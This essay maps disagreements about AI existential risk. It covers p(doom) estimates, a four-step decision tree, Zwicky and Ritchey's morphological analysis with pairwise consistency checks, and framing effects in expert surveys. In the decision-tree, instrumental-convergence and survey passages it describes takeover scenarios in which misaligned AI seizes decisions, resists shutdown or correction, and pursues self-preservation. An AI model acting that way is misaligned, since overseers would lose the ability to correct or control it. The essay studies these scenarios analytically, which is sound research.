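# Mapping disagreements about AI risk by breaking positions into component questions

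## Positions on AI risk and their component questions

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Computer scientists, philosophers, economists and forecasters have tried to estimate how likely this is. Many give a single probability, called p(doom) in the field, and their answers range from almost zero to almost one. Some researchers therefore also ask people to answer *component questions*, which are narrower questions such as when AI will match human experts or how often it will pursue goals its makers did not intend. They hope to learn where two people disagree, where one person's view contradicts itself, and which views nobody has yet thought through.

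### The spread of stated probabilities

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is at the top of the range of p(doom) estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives his estimate as 99%, while TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives it as 99.999999%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is at the bottom, with an estimate below 0.01%. Many of the best-known estimates lie in between. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Superforecasters, generalists whom researchers select for their accuracy on short-range questions, give far lower estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses 0.38% as the superforecasters' figure.

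This spread arises partly because people are answering different questions. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Axios also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", a much less specific outcome. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne look a few thousand years ahead and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI holds political power but still lets people run their own lives.

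Even one person can give two different estimates. Hinton's appears as 10–20% in Axios and about 50% in Growiec and Prettner. In a 2024 question-and-answer session, he gave a figure above 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after allowing for other people's opinions. He has also said that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Stricter wording would remove some of the spread in p(doom) estimates, but probably not most of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for arriving at p(doom). Each person weighs timelines, the difficulty of making AI safe, the quality of government and the ways things could fail, then reports only the result. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is an attempt to recover some of the missing information. It groups people by whether they think outside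 controls on AI are good enough, and treats the size of their estimates as secondary.

### One number, several positions

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, offer a compact way to see how much a total leaves out. They draw a decision tree with four branching points and give each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened:

- p₁: transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a set period.
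- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer interfere.
- p₃: its goals at that moment conflict with long-run human flourishing. This is a case of *misalignment*, the condition of an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend.
- p₄: its goals were good at first, but they go wrong later and the system does not let anyone correct them.

Catastrophe, which for Growiec and Prettner means extinction or permanent disempowerment, follows if the goals are bad from the start or if they go bad and stay bad:

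p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

As far as they know, nobody has asked experts for these four values. They invented sets of values that roughly reproduce well-known totals, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to the people behind those totals. Here are five of their nine sets, under the names they chose:

| Set of values | AI arrives (p₁) | AI takes over (p₂) | Misaligned at takeover (p₃) | Cannot be corrected later (p₄) | p(doom) |
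|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 20% for Alignment or Control | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% |

"Radically Agnostic" and "Machines of Loving Grace" both have a total of 19%, so a survey that recorded only totals could not distinguish them. Yet the agnostic is unsure at every step, while the holder of "Machines of Loving Grace" is sure that transformative AI is coming and thinks people will probably keep control of it. Raising p₃ in "Grok Will Know Better" from 0.1 to 0.15 brings its total to 19% too. Its holder would then disagree with the agnostic on all four components, since they think AI will certainly arrive, will probably take over and will very probably be benign. The two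 would presumably also spend a safety budget differently. The agnostic could gain from work on any of the four steps, but someone who already expects to lose control has to rely mostly on the AI's goals being good.

People can also reach very different totals while disagreeing on only one component question. "20% for Alignment or Control" has a total of 73%, but if only the chance that transformative AI arrives in the period changes, from 0.95 to 0.05, the total drops to about 4%. Someone with the first estimate sounds like a pessimist and someone with the second like a sceptic, but they agree about everything that would happen once such AI existed. Debating whether a powerful AI would be friendly would therefore not help them resolve their disagreement.

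This tree is only one way to break down the problem. Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, and say that the full risk is therefore larger. Two people could also agree on p₁ to p₄ but have quite different catastrophes in mind. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive route, in which an uncontrollable system openly takes over, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar division. If E is a permanent existential outcome and C is an AI-driven catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, the total risk is P(E and C) plus P(E without C), where the second term covers cases such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power.

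Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive, rather than how AI might destroy it. They name four ways: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful; humanity bans the research; powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us; or people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that would destroy us. Two optimists, one counting on scientific barriers and the other on detection, may give the same low probability of catastrophe but share hardly any beliefs about AI. Choosing the component questions is therefore itself a judgement, and a badly chosen list can hide a disagreement about as well as a single probability can.

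### The questions that recur

There is no agreed list of component questions. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page of the disputes that people in the field return to most, has dozens of entries. Six themes come up repeatedly.

*Timelines* are the dates by which people expect AI to match or pass human experts. The forecasts that Growiec and Prettner had gathered by April 2026 ranged from 2027 to 2047. The date matters because a short timeline leaves less time for safety research.

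Another question is how fast AI would progress beyond human level, which the field calls takeoff. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and AI might go from roughly human level to vastly better in a very short time. Limits on energy, chips or data could slow this down. Experts are divided enough that the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

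Whether AI systems could be misaligned depends first on whether they have goals at all. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls that his main objection in January 2025 was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. He now regards his old objections as the most basic level of a debate in which each argument has well-known rejoinders, and those rejoinders have answers of their own. One argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes goals as an explicit premise. The argument is that people will build AI agents that pursue goals, they will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and the agents will be competent enough to gain power, so AI will end up steering the future against human interests. A reader can reject any one of these premises and accept the others.

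The usual explanation for why a system with odd goals would be dangerous, and not merely useless, is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. Whatever an AI's goals are, it is more likely to achieve them if it stays switched on, keeps those goals intact and acquires resources. People who accept this think misalignment could easily lead to conflict with humans, while people who reject it can expect many misaligned systems but little catastrophe. Many experts have apparently never considered the matter, since only 21% of the 111 in Field's survey had heard of the term.

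A separate question is whether humans can correct failures. *List of disagreements in AI safety* includes whether small failures will come before a large one and whether a failure will be easy to notice. Growiec and Prettner argue that once an AI controls the critical decisions, it will not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it, so people have to get its goals right on the first try. Others expect to catch dangerous systems early, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that this can work indefinitely, because ever more powerful systems require ever more reliable safeguards and reliability has limits.

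The last theme is how society responds. Governments might ban the most dangerous research, but each also wants the benefits, and no country or company can stop the race alone. Firms face a smaller version of the same problem when a competitor cuts costs by handing its decisions to AI.

The answers to these questions depend on one another. A fast takeoff makes failures harder to correct, and an early arrival gives governments less time to act. An answer such as "30% for misalignment" therefore means little unless the person giving it states what it assumes, for example that AI has arrived and has already taken over.

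A *configuration* is a position written out in full, with one answer to each component question. The *position space* is the set of all configurations. Six questions with three possible answers each give 3⁶ = 729 of them. A *crux* is a component question whose answer would change someone's view on the main question. The same question can be a crux for one person and nearly irrelevant to another. The person at 4% thinks AI would be very dangerous but is unlikely to arrive in the period. Learning that it was certain to arrive would raise their estimate to 77%, while the holder of "Nothing Ever Changes" would go from 0.38% to 1.9%.

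### Three claims and how to judge them

People who recommend decomposition make three claims for it, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Proponents of breaking positions into component questions claim that it finds cruxes, the questions whose answers would change people's views. A correlation between people's answers to a component question and their overall estimates of risk is weak evidence for this. People with short timelines may well give a high p(doom), but a general attitude to AI could produce both answers, and Field found that experts' beliefs fall into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. It is stronger evidence if people say beforehand how much each possible answer would change their estimate of the risk, as sceptical and concerned forecasters did in a joint project in 2023. The strongest test would be to wait for the answer and see whether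 their estimates do change. The claim succeeds if a short list of questions accounts for much of the gap between two camps, and if the same list also does so for people who didn't help write it.

The claim about inconsistencies looks easier to test. Someone who gives 0.5 for each of Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities but states a p(doom) of 1% seems to have made a mistake, because the formula gives 19% for those answers. But this person may be counting only extinction, whereas the formula also includes disempowerment, or may have a shorter period in mind. *List of disagreements in AI safety* similarly warns that some or most of the disputes it lists may only be confusions about definitions. To succeed, a study has to find incompatible answers from the same person about the same event and period. Ideally, that person also recognizes the conflict when someone points it out and changes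 one of the answers.

Decomposition is also said to reveal combinations of answers that nobody has examined. This is almost certain to be true, since there are 729 configurations and far fewer published positions, but many of the unexamined combinations don't merit attention. A discovery is useful only if the answers are compatible, a literature search finds nobody who has worked the combination through, and doing so has some consequence, such as identifying a danger nobody has planned for or a policy that makes sense only in that case. The accumulative route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* illustrates the kind of combination to look for. Assuming that catastrophe requires a sudden takeover rules out a future in which no AI ever seizes power and humanity still cannot recover. Such a find counts in favour of decomposition only if the list of questions led someone to it, rather than just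 helping them classify it afterwards.

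## Morphological analysis and the check for consistency

Morphological analysis is a method for listing every combination of answers to a set of questions and then removing the combinations that contradict themselves. Engineers and defence planners have used it mostly on problems they could not reduce to equations. Applied to AI risk, it gives the full range of positions, including those nobody holds, and the analyst has to say exactly why each removed position is inconsistent.

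### Zwicky, Ritchey and the problem of size

The method comes from Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology. According to the Swedish Morphological Society's short biography, *Fritz Zwicky*, he helped coin "supernova", was the first to propose neutron stars and found early evidence of dark matter. In the 1940s he used his method to survey the possible kinds of jet engine. Zwicky (1948), in *Fritz Zwicky*, an Oxford lecture, called the method "an orderly way of looking at things". He argued that even the richest nation could not afford to experiment at random along every line of technical development.

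*Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey, 1998) simplifies one of Zwicky's own exercises. It describes a machine by the form of energy it starts with, the form it transmits and the form it stores. Each can be kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal or nuclear, so there are 5³ = 125 possible chains. Kinetic to electrical to chemical is hydroelectric power stored in a battery, and chemical to thermal to kinetic is a combustion engine that spins up a flywheel. Many of the others match no familiar machine, so an engineer has to work out whether they are impossible or have just been overlooked.

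Zwicky wanted to examine every configuration. That is feasible with 125, but a Swedish study of the future of the country's bomb shelters had ten questions and more than 100,000 configurations. In the 1980s Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland independently published the same shortcut, which is to judge pairs of answers instead of whole configurations. If two answers cannot both hold, every configuration containing both is impossible. With ten questions and three answers to each, excluding one pair removes 3⁸ = 6,561 configurations.

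Tom Ritchey, a social anthropologist with a background in mathematics and computing, named this step *cross-consistency assessment*. He was then working at the Swedish defence research agency, where planners had prepared for a single enemy throughout the Cold War and now faced many vaguer threats. In *Wicked Problems*, Ritchey (2011) says he began writing software for the method in 1995 and went on to run more than 100 projects with it. People have since used the method well beyond defence, in fields that include creative writing (Álvarez and Ritchey 2015, *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*).

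### The steps of an analysis

A group of specialists first chooses the questions. Ritchey keeps these groups to seven or eight people, because in larger groups they start addressing the whole group instead of talking to one another. He also wants an outside facilitator with no stake in the problem. A typical analysis takes two to six days of workshops.

For each question, the group then lists the possible answers. These should normally be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that everyone can choose exactly one. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, also allows lists from which people may choose several answers, if the group marks those lists. Answers that look silly or offensive stay on the list at this stage. The later checks will show whether they fit with any answers to the other questions.

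Counting comes next. If the questions have v₁, v₂, … vₙ possible answers, the number of configurations is

v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

The number of pairs of questions is n(n − 1)/2. For each of these, the group has to compare every answer to one question with every answer to the other, so the number of pair judgements is the sum of vᵢvⱼ over all pairs of questions. If every question has three answers, the numbers grow as follows:

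| Questions | Pairs of questions | Pair judgements | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 54 | 81 |
| 6 | 15 | 135 | 729 |
| 8 | 28 | 252 | 6,561 |
| 10 | 45 | 405 | 59,049 |

The shortcut saves little work with four questions. With ten, a group can make the required 405 judgements in a few days, but could not realistically read all 59,049 configurations.

The group then considers whether the two answers in each pair are consistent. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, uses three grades: a good fit, possible but doubtful, and impossible. He insists on writing down the reason for every judgement that isn't obvious, because people forget their reasons quickly and outsiders will ask for them. In a dispute about AI risk, a person whose position the group has ruled out can use this record to find the pair responsible and challenge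 the reason.

Finally, the group studies the surviving configurations, usually by fixing one or two answers and seeing which answers to the other questions remain possible.

### Logical, empirical and normative grounds

There are three different reasons for excluding a pair. Some pairs are *logically* impossible because of what the words mean. In the bomb-shelter study, giving everyone in Sweden the same quality of shelter contradicted building only in the largest cities. Other exclusions are *empirical*, because the pair conflicts with what people know about the world. In a Japanese study of disasters, Ritchey's group ruled out preventing earthquakes as a strategy, since nobody can yet do that, although better buildings can reduce the damage.

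A *normative* exclusion rests on a judgement about what people ought to do. Swedish fire chiefs told Ritchey that it was possible to supply crews with expensive equipment for chemical accidents but not the training to use it, but they excluded this combination because they thought it bad policy. Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, tells groups to make normative judgements after the logical and empirical ones, so that they find out what is possible before deciding what is desirable.

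Normative exclusions would especially distort a map of views on AI. Suppose one question is how likely a catastrophe is, and another is whether companies should continue to build more powerful systems. Some people answer "above 10%" and "continue". Others find that combination reckless and would want to exclude it, but a map without it would misrepresent the debate.

Empirical exclusions need some care for the same reason. Ritchey's groups were mostly asking which futures or policies were possible, so an answer that conflicted with the evidence was a good candidate for removal. Someone mapping beliefs has a different aim, because a belief can conflict with the evidence and still have many adherents. Only a logical contradiction shows that a position is incoherent, so it would be better to give empirically doubtful pairs the middle grade than to exclude them.

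### A worked example

Here is a small set of component questions about AI risk, with three answers to each:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Arrival: when does AI match experts at nearly all tasks? | By 2035; 2035 to 2100; not by 2100 |
| Takeoff: how fast does AI then move far beyond human level? | Within two years; more slowly; not this century |
| Goals: how often do unintended goals arise in advanced AI? | Usually; sometimes; rarely |
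| Risk: how likely is an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100? | Below 1%; 1 to 10%; above 10% |

Four questions with three answers each allow 3⁴ = 81 configurations and require 54 pair judgements. Two of the exclusions involve the answer "not by 2100", which is incompatible with both "within two years" and "more slowly" because AI that fails to match experts this century cannot move far beyond them this century. These exclusions are logical only once the group has settled the wording. If "more slowly" could describe a takeoff that begins in 2150, it would not contradict "not by 2100". Ritchey, who calls the process of checking pairs a "garbage detector", considers finding such ambiguities one of its main benefits.

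The other excluded pair is "rarely" and "above 10%". If unintended goals are the main way AI could cause a catastrophe, and they rarely arise, a risk above 10% looks too high.

Arrival and takeoff have nine pairs of answers, of which seven remain after the exclusions. Goals and risk also have nine, of which eight remain. No exclusion connects arrival or takeoff to goals or risk, so each of the seven pairs can be combined with each of the eight, leaving 7 × 8 = 56 configurations.

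That is 69% of the original 81, compared with between 1% and 10% in most of Ritchey's models. He found the same contrast within a Swedish study of waste management, in which one group listed policies and another listed possible futures. Checking pairs cut the policy configurations from 34,560 to 480. The futures group couldn't reduce its 20,736 configurations this way, because a combination that seems improbable now might well occur in 50 years, so it picked eight contrasting futures by hand. Views about AI up to 2100 also concern the long-term future, so we should expect the check to remove few of them, and a long list of survivors isn't a sign that somebody did the check badly.

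The configurations that pass the consistency check also show how much a single estimate of risk leaves out. The answer "above 10%" is consistent with 14 of them, which combine two answers about goals with seven about arrival and takeoff.

The example also shows that some of the most important disagreements have little to do with consistency. Ritchey recommends merging neighbouring answers if they receive the same judgements throughout, since the extra detail makes no difference to the model. Four pairs here meet that condition: "by 2035" and "2035 to 2100", "within two years" and "more slowly", "usually" and "sometimes", and "below 1%" and "1 to 10%". Merging all four would leave 16 configurations, nine of them consistent. But many disputes about AI risk depend on whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2090, so anyone mapping disagreements should keep these answers separate, despite Ritchey's advice.

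### The exclusion that doesn't hold up

The case for excluding the combination of "rarely" and "above 10%" assumes that a catastrophe would need misaligned AI. Zwicky had a general technique for such assumptions, which he called negation and construction. As he explained in *The morphological approach*, one denies a statement that others treat as absolute and tries to build something more general from the denial.

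AI could cause an existential catastrophe while doing what its makers intended. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), which applies morphological analysis to the future of AI, lists misuse and structural risks as separate classes, alongside accidents and risks from AI agents. A group of people could use an obedient system to design a weapon. Systems that work as intended could also bring about a gradual and permanent loss of human power. Someone who takes either danger seriously can consistently answer "rarely" and "above 10%".

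The word "rarely" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the rate per system or the chance that unintended goals arise in any system at all. If they arise in one system out of 10,000 and there are a million systems, 100 will have them, and one might be enough. People can therefore give different answers about risk depending on which meaning they have in mind.

So the pair should have the middle grade, doubtful but possible. Restoring it raises the number of surviving configurations from 56 to 63. The seven restored ones are some of the more interesting in the set, because they describe people who worry a great deal about AI but would gain little reassurance from progress on alignment. Excluding the pair would have classed a reasonable position as a contradiction because of one judgement that most alignment researchers might have accepted without discussion.

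A group can also exclude too much by reasoning through several steps at once. For example, it might rule out combining arrival "by 2035" with a risk "below 1%" because early arrival leaves less time for safety research, which could leave more systems with unintended goals, which could raise the risk. Ritchey warns against this because the two answers are related only through other questions, and the group should make its judgements on those questions instead. The exclusion would also leave out everyone who thinks that AI will arrive soon and be safe.

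### What pairwise checks miss

Someone might answer that AI will match experts by 2035, that it will then move far beyond human level within two years, that unintended goals usually arise, and that the risk of existential catastrophe is below 1%. This combination is strange because it implies that vastly superhuman systems with unintended goals will soon be common but will almost certainly not cause an existential catastrophe.

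Yet this combination of answers passes all six pair checks. A fast takeoff is compatible with low risk because the systems might have good goals. Unintended goals are compatible with low risk because the systems might never become very powerful. Arrival by 2035 is compatible with each of the other three answers. Each pair passes because one can imagine a favorable answer to some other question, but the four answers together rule out both good goals and systems that never become very powerful.

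The position could still make sense if people were able to detect and switch off dangerous systems, however capable they were. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe this as one route to survival, but the example has no question about it. Suppose we add a question about whether people can correct faulty AI systems reliably, sometimes or rarely. If the optimist answers "reliably", the position no longer looks strange. The added question brings the totals to 243 configurations and 90 pair judgements.

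Adding the question doesn't fix the check. The same four answers with "rarely" for human control also pass every pairwise check. Low risk and poor control are compatible if the systems have good goals, and poor control is compatible with bad goals. To exclude this combination, someone has to look at the answers about takeoff, goals, control and risk together.

Ritchey acknowledges that whether two answers are compatible often depends on a third. He thinks this does no harm in many cases, because the group should allow any pair that is possible under some circumstances. He gives costs as an exception, since any two items on a list may be affordable while all of them together exceed the budget. His software lets groups judge three or more answers at once, but if a model needs many such judgements, he suggests using another kind of model.

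Such judgements are likely to be common on AI risk, because most arguments for a high risk, like Growiec and Prettner's tree, need several conditions to hold at once. Judging every set of three answers in the original example would take 108 judgements, so it is quicker to read all 81 configurations. With ten questions, there are 3,240 sets of three, and a group would have to decide which of them to judge.

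Passing the pair checks is therefore weak evidence that a position is coherent. Failing one on logical grounds is much stronger evidence that it isn't, provided everyone understands the answers the same way.

### Who chooses the questions?

One objection is that the analyst decides the outcome by choosing the questions. An optimist who expects a fast takeoff looks confused if the list omits a question about human control, but reasonable if it includes one. Zwicky said his method was meant to find all the solutions to a given problem, but it can find only those that the chosen questions and answers can express.

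Ritchey concedes that the output is no better than the input, but argues that morphological analysis exposes bad input sooner than other methods because a group can't judge whether two answers are compatible until it agrees on what they mean. He has often seen specialists with 20 years in the same field discover that they were using its basic terms differently. He also treats the list of questions as provisional, since groups regularly rename, split or replace questions after first trying to check pairs.

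This reply is convincing for vague questions, such as the one about how "rarely" unintended goals arise, but less so for missing ones. None of the 54 judgements in the example would have shown that a question about human control was missing. The gap became clear from reading a surviving configuration and wondering how anyone could believe it. That is a reason to spend more time on the surviving configurations than on the pairs, and to start with those that seem absurd. Ritchey tells groups to keep an open mind about combinations that initially seem "just plain weird".

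As a further safeguard, Ritchey wants the main parties to a dispute in the room. In one variant of the method, each party fills in a position on every question, and the group then checks the positions against one another. He aims for what facilitators call second-order consensus, in which people understand the reasons for others' positions and so accept that they differ, even without agreeing on a solution. For AI risk, a sceptic and a pessimist would both have to approve the list before anybody used it to judge either of them.

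Even then, different groups might exclude different pairs. Ritchey reports trials in which several groups received the same questions and answers, and he found it useful to bring them together to discuss where they disagreed. He doesn't report how often they agreed, and we would need to know that before treating an exclusion as more than one group's opinion.

### Probabilities and boxes

Another objection is that people's views on AI are mostly matters of degree. Someone might give AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 30% chance of arriving between then and 2100, which a single box cannot record. The boundaries between boxes are also arbitrary. Estimates of 9% and 11% fall in different boxes, while Amodei's 25% and Yampolskiy's 99% fall in the same one.

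Boxes can even create contradictions that aren't there. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that unintended goals will be rare and a 30% chance that they will be usual. They put the risk of catastrophe at 1% in the first case and 40% in the second. Their overall estimate is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 12.7%

They would answer "rarely" when asked for their best guess about goals and "above 10%" when asked about risk. The worked example excluded this pair, but there is nothing wrong with their reasoning, even if misalignment is the only danger they have in mind.

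Ritchey replies to this objection in two ways. First, he argues that many long-range social questions have no well-grounded probabilities to record. He follows the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. What Ritchey calls *genuine uncertainty* arises partly because people react unpredictably to events and to each other, and partly because nobody has thought of some outcomes yet. On this view, a group does better to ask what is possible than to invent percentages. Second, he argues that answers shouldn't be more precise than the knowledge behind them, which would count against replacing three broad boxes with twenty narrow ones.

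This has some merit, given that Hinton describes such estimates as wild guesses, but it doesn't fit the debate about AI risk very well, because people in that debate state probabilities and base decisions on them. Two people may agree entirely about what is possible and disagree only about whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 50%. Ritchey's point about outcomes that nobody has thought of also counts against his own method, since those outcomes won't appear on any list of answers either.

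His other answer is to use morphological analysis as a first stage before building a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. Building one requires a list of variables, their possible values, the dependencies between them, the direction of each dependency and its strength. A morphological analysis supplies the first three. Ritchey found that groups who tried to do everything at once became confused because they argued about causes and numbers before agreeing on the variables.

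In the worked example, risk would depend on arrival, takeoff and goals, which have 27 combinations of answers. Excluding "not by 2100" with the two answers that put takeoff in this century leaves 21. A person would then give a probability for each combination and a probability of catastrophe in each. Multiplying the two probabilities for each combination and adding the results gives an overall estimate, which researchers can compare with the figure the person states directly. The optimist who expects a fast takeoff and bad goals would have to give a probability of catastrophe for that case, and would probably mention human control when doing so. An inconsistency would now be a mismatch between numbers rather than a forbidden pair of answers, and researchers can look for such mismatches in ordinary survey answers.

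## Inconsistent answers in expert surveys

Researchers have put component questions about AI to thousands of experts, so there are plenty of real answers to check for mismatches. "Inconsistent" can mean four different things here, though, and not all of them are mistakes by the person answering:

- A *contradiction* is a pair of statements that cannot both be true, such as "AI will match experts by 2035" and "AI will not match experts this century".
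- *Incoherent probabilities* are numbers that break the rules of probability, such as a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance that it ever does.
- A *framing effect* occurs when people give different answers to two questions that mean the same thing.
- A *discursive dilemma* occurs when the majority of a group accepts some premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, even though every member is consistent.

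Published survey results mostly give totals for the whole sample rather than each person's answers, but simple arithmetic can sometimes recover part of the missing information.

### Tools and agents

Field set out to learn why experts disagree about AI risk, and emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% replied, and two-thirds of the respondents were academics. To write the questions, Field took transcripts of 42 interviews in which AI researchers had responded to arguments for existential risk, used the language model Claude to extract their objections, and turned the commonest into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale before and after reading a short passage about AI. These are the percentages who agreed beforehand:

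| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to worry about | 42% |
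| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

AGI here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

Some of these answers tend to go together. People who thought the risks were overstated were also more likely to think that AIs would be mere tools and that someone could always turn them off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The "uncontrollable agent" view is that drives for self-preservation will emerge and that researchers should be concerned. Field clustered statements rather than people, linking two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so plenty of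 respondents could have held a mixture of the two views.

The contrast between professions is also less reliable than it looks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 on the statement that the risks are overstated, while people in industry averaged 3.57. But the safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since all nine are multiples of one-seventh.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. That share was 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence. According to Field's abstract, 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15%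 agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read that research. The correlation is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. The reading passages, one of them by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, barely changed anyone's answers, although a five-minute passage is a weak test.

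### Concerned, but less than others

If 77% say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% say people overstate those risks, the two groups add up to 120% of the sample. Provided the same people answered both questions, between 20% and 43% must have agreed with both statements.

A person can consistently believe that people overstate a risk and that researchers should be concerned about it. Whether people overstate the risk depends on what they say about it, while whether researchers should be concerned depends on how large it is and how much they could do about it. Someone who keeps hearing estimates of 20% but believes the real figure is 2% thinks others are exaggerating tenfold, and can still reasonably think that a 2% chance of catastrophe deserves concern. A group doing the pair checks of morphological analysis would have to accept this combination as consistent.

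In another overlap, which is a little harder to explain, at least 19% of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too far away to worry about. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that less capable AI could cause, or that people could cause with it. Nobody can tell from the totals whether they were, and asking those respondents a follow-up question would have been more useful than adding a tenth statement. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) used interviews with 25 researchers, which allow follow-up questions.

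The overlap does show that the two clusters describe many people badly. The statement about overstatement belongs to the "tool" view and the statement about concern to the "agent" view, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with part of each view. Much larger surveys have found a similar mixture. In 2023, 68% of AI researchers thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all the researchers, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

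### All tasks and all occupations

That 2023 survey is one of a series by the research group AI Impacts, which has questioned researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the dates they predicted are now mostly of historical interest. But the surveys remain unusually good evidence about framing effects, because AI Impacts asked about the same events in several ways and randomly assigned respondents to different versions.

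Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance:

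| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do everything a surgeon does, it is hard to see why automating surgery would take another 69 years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes the two questions in the 2016 survey as logically equivalent.

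The gap is just as clear in the raw answers, so it isn't a side effect of combining the forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers for 2023. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

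Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But the questions were assigned at random, so the gap must come from the questions rather than the people. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, but offer several possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that respondents ignored the instruction and took the automation of an occupation to mean that employers had replaced the workers. This is an easy mistake to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the later date the same way, stating that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

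The earlier questions may also have made people think of hard cases. Before forecasting the automation of all occupations, respondents forecast it for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. The people forecasting all tasks were not asked these questions first. A separate 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggests how much the last few tasks affect forecasts. Its median respondent expected an even chance of AI being able to do 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years, but 99% in 50 years. Someone who has just thought about the final 1% will probably give a late date.

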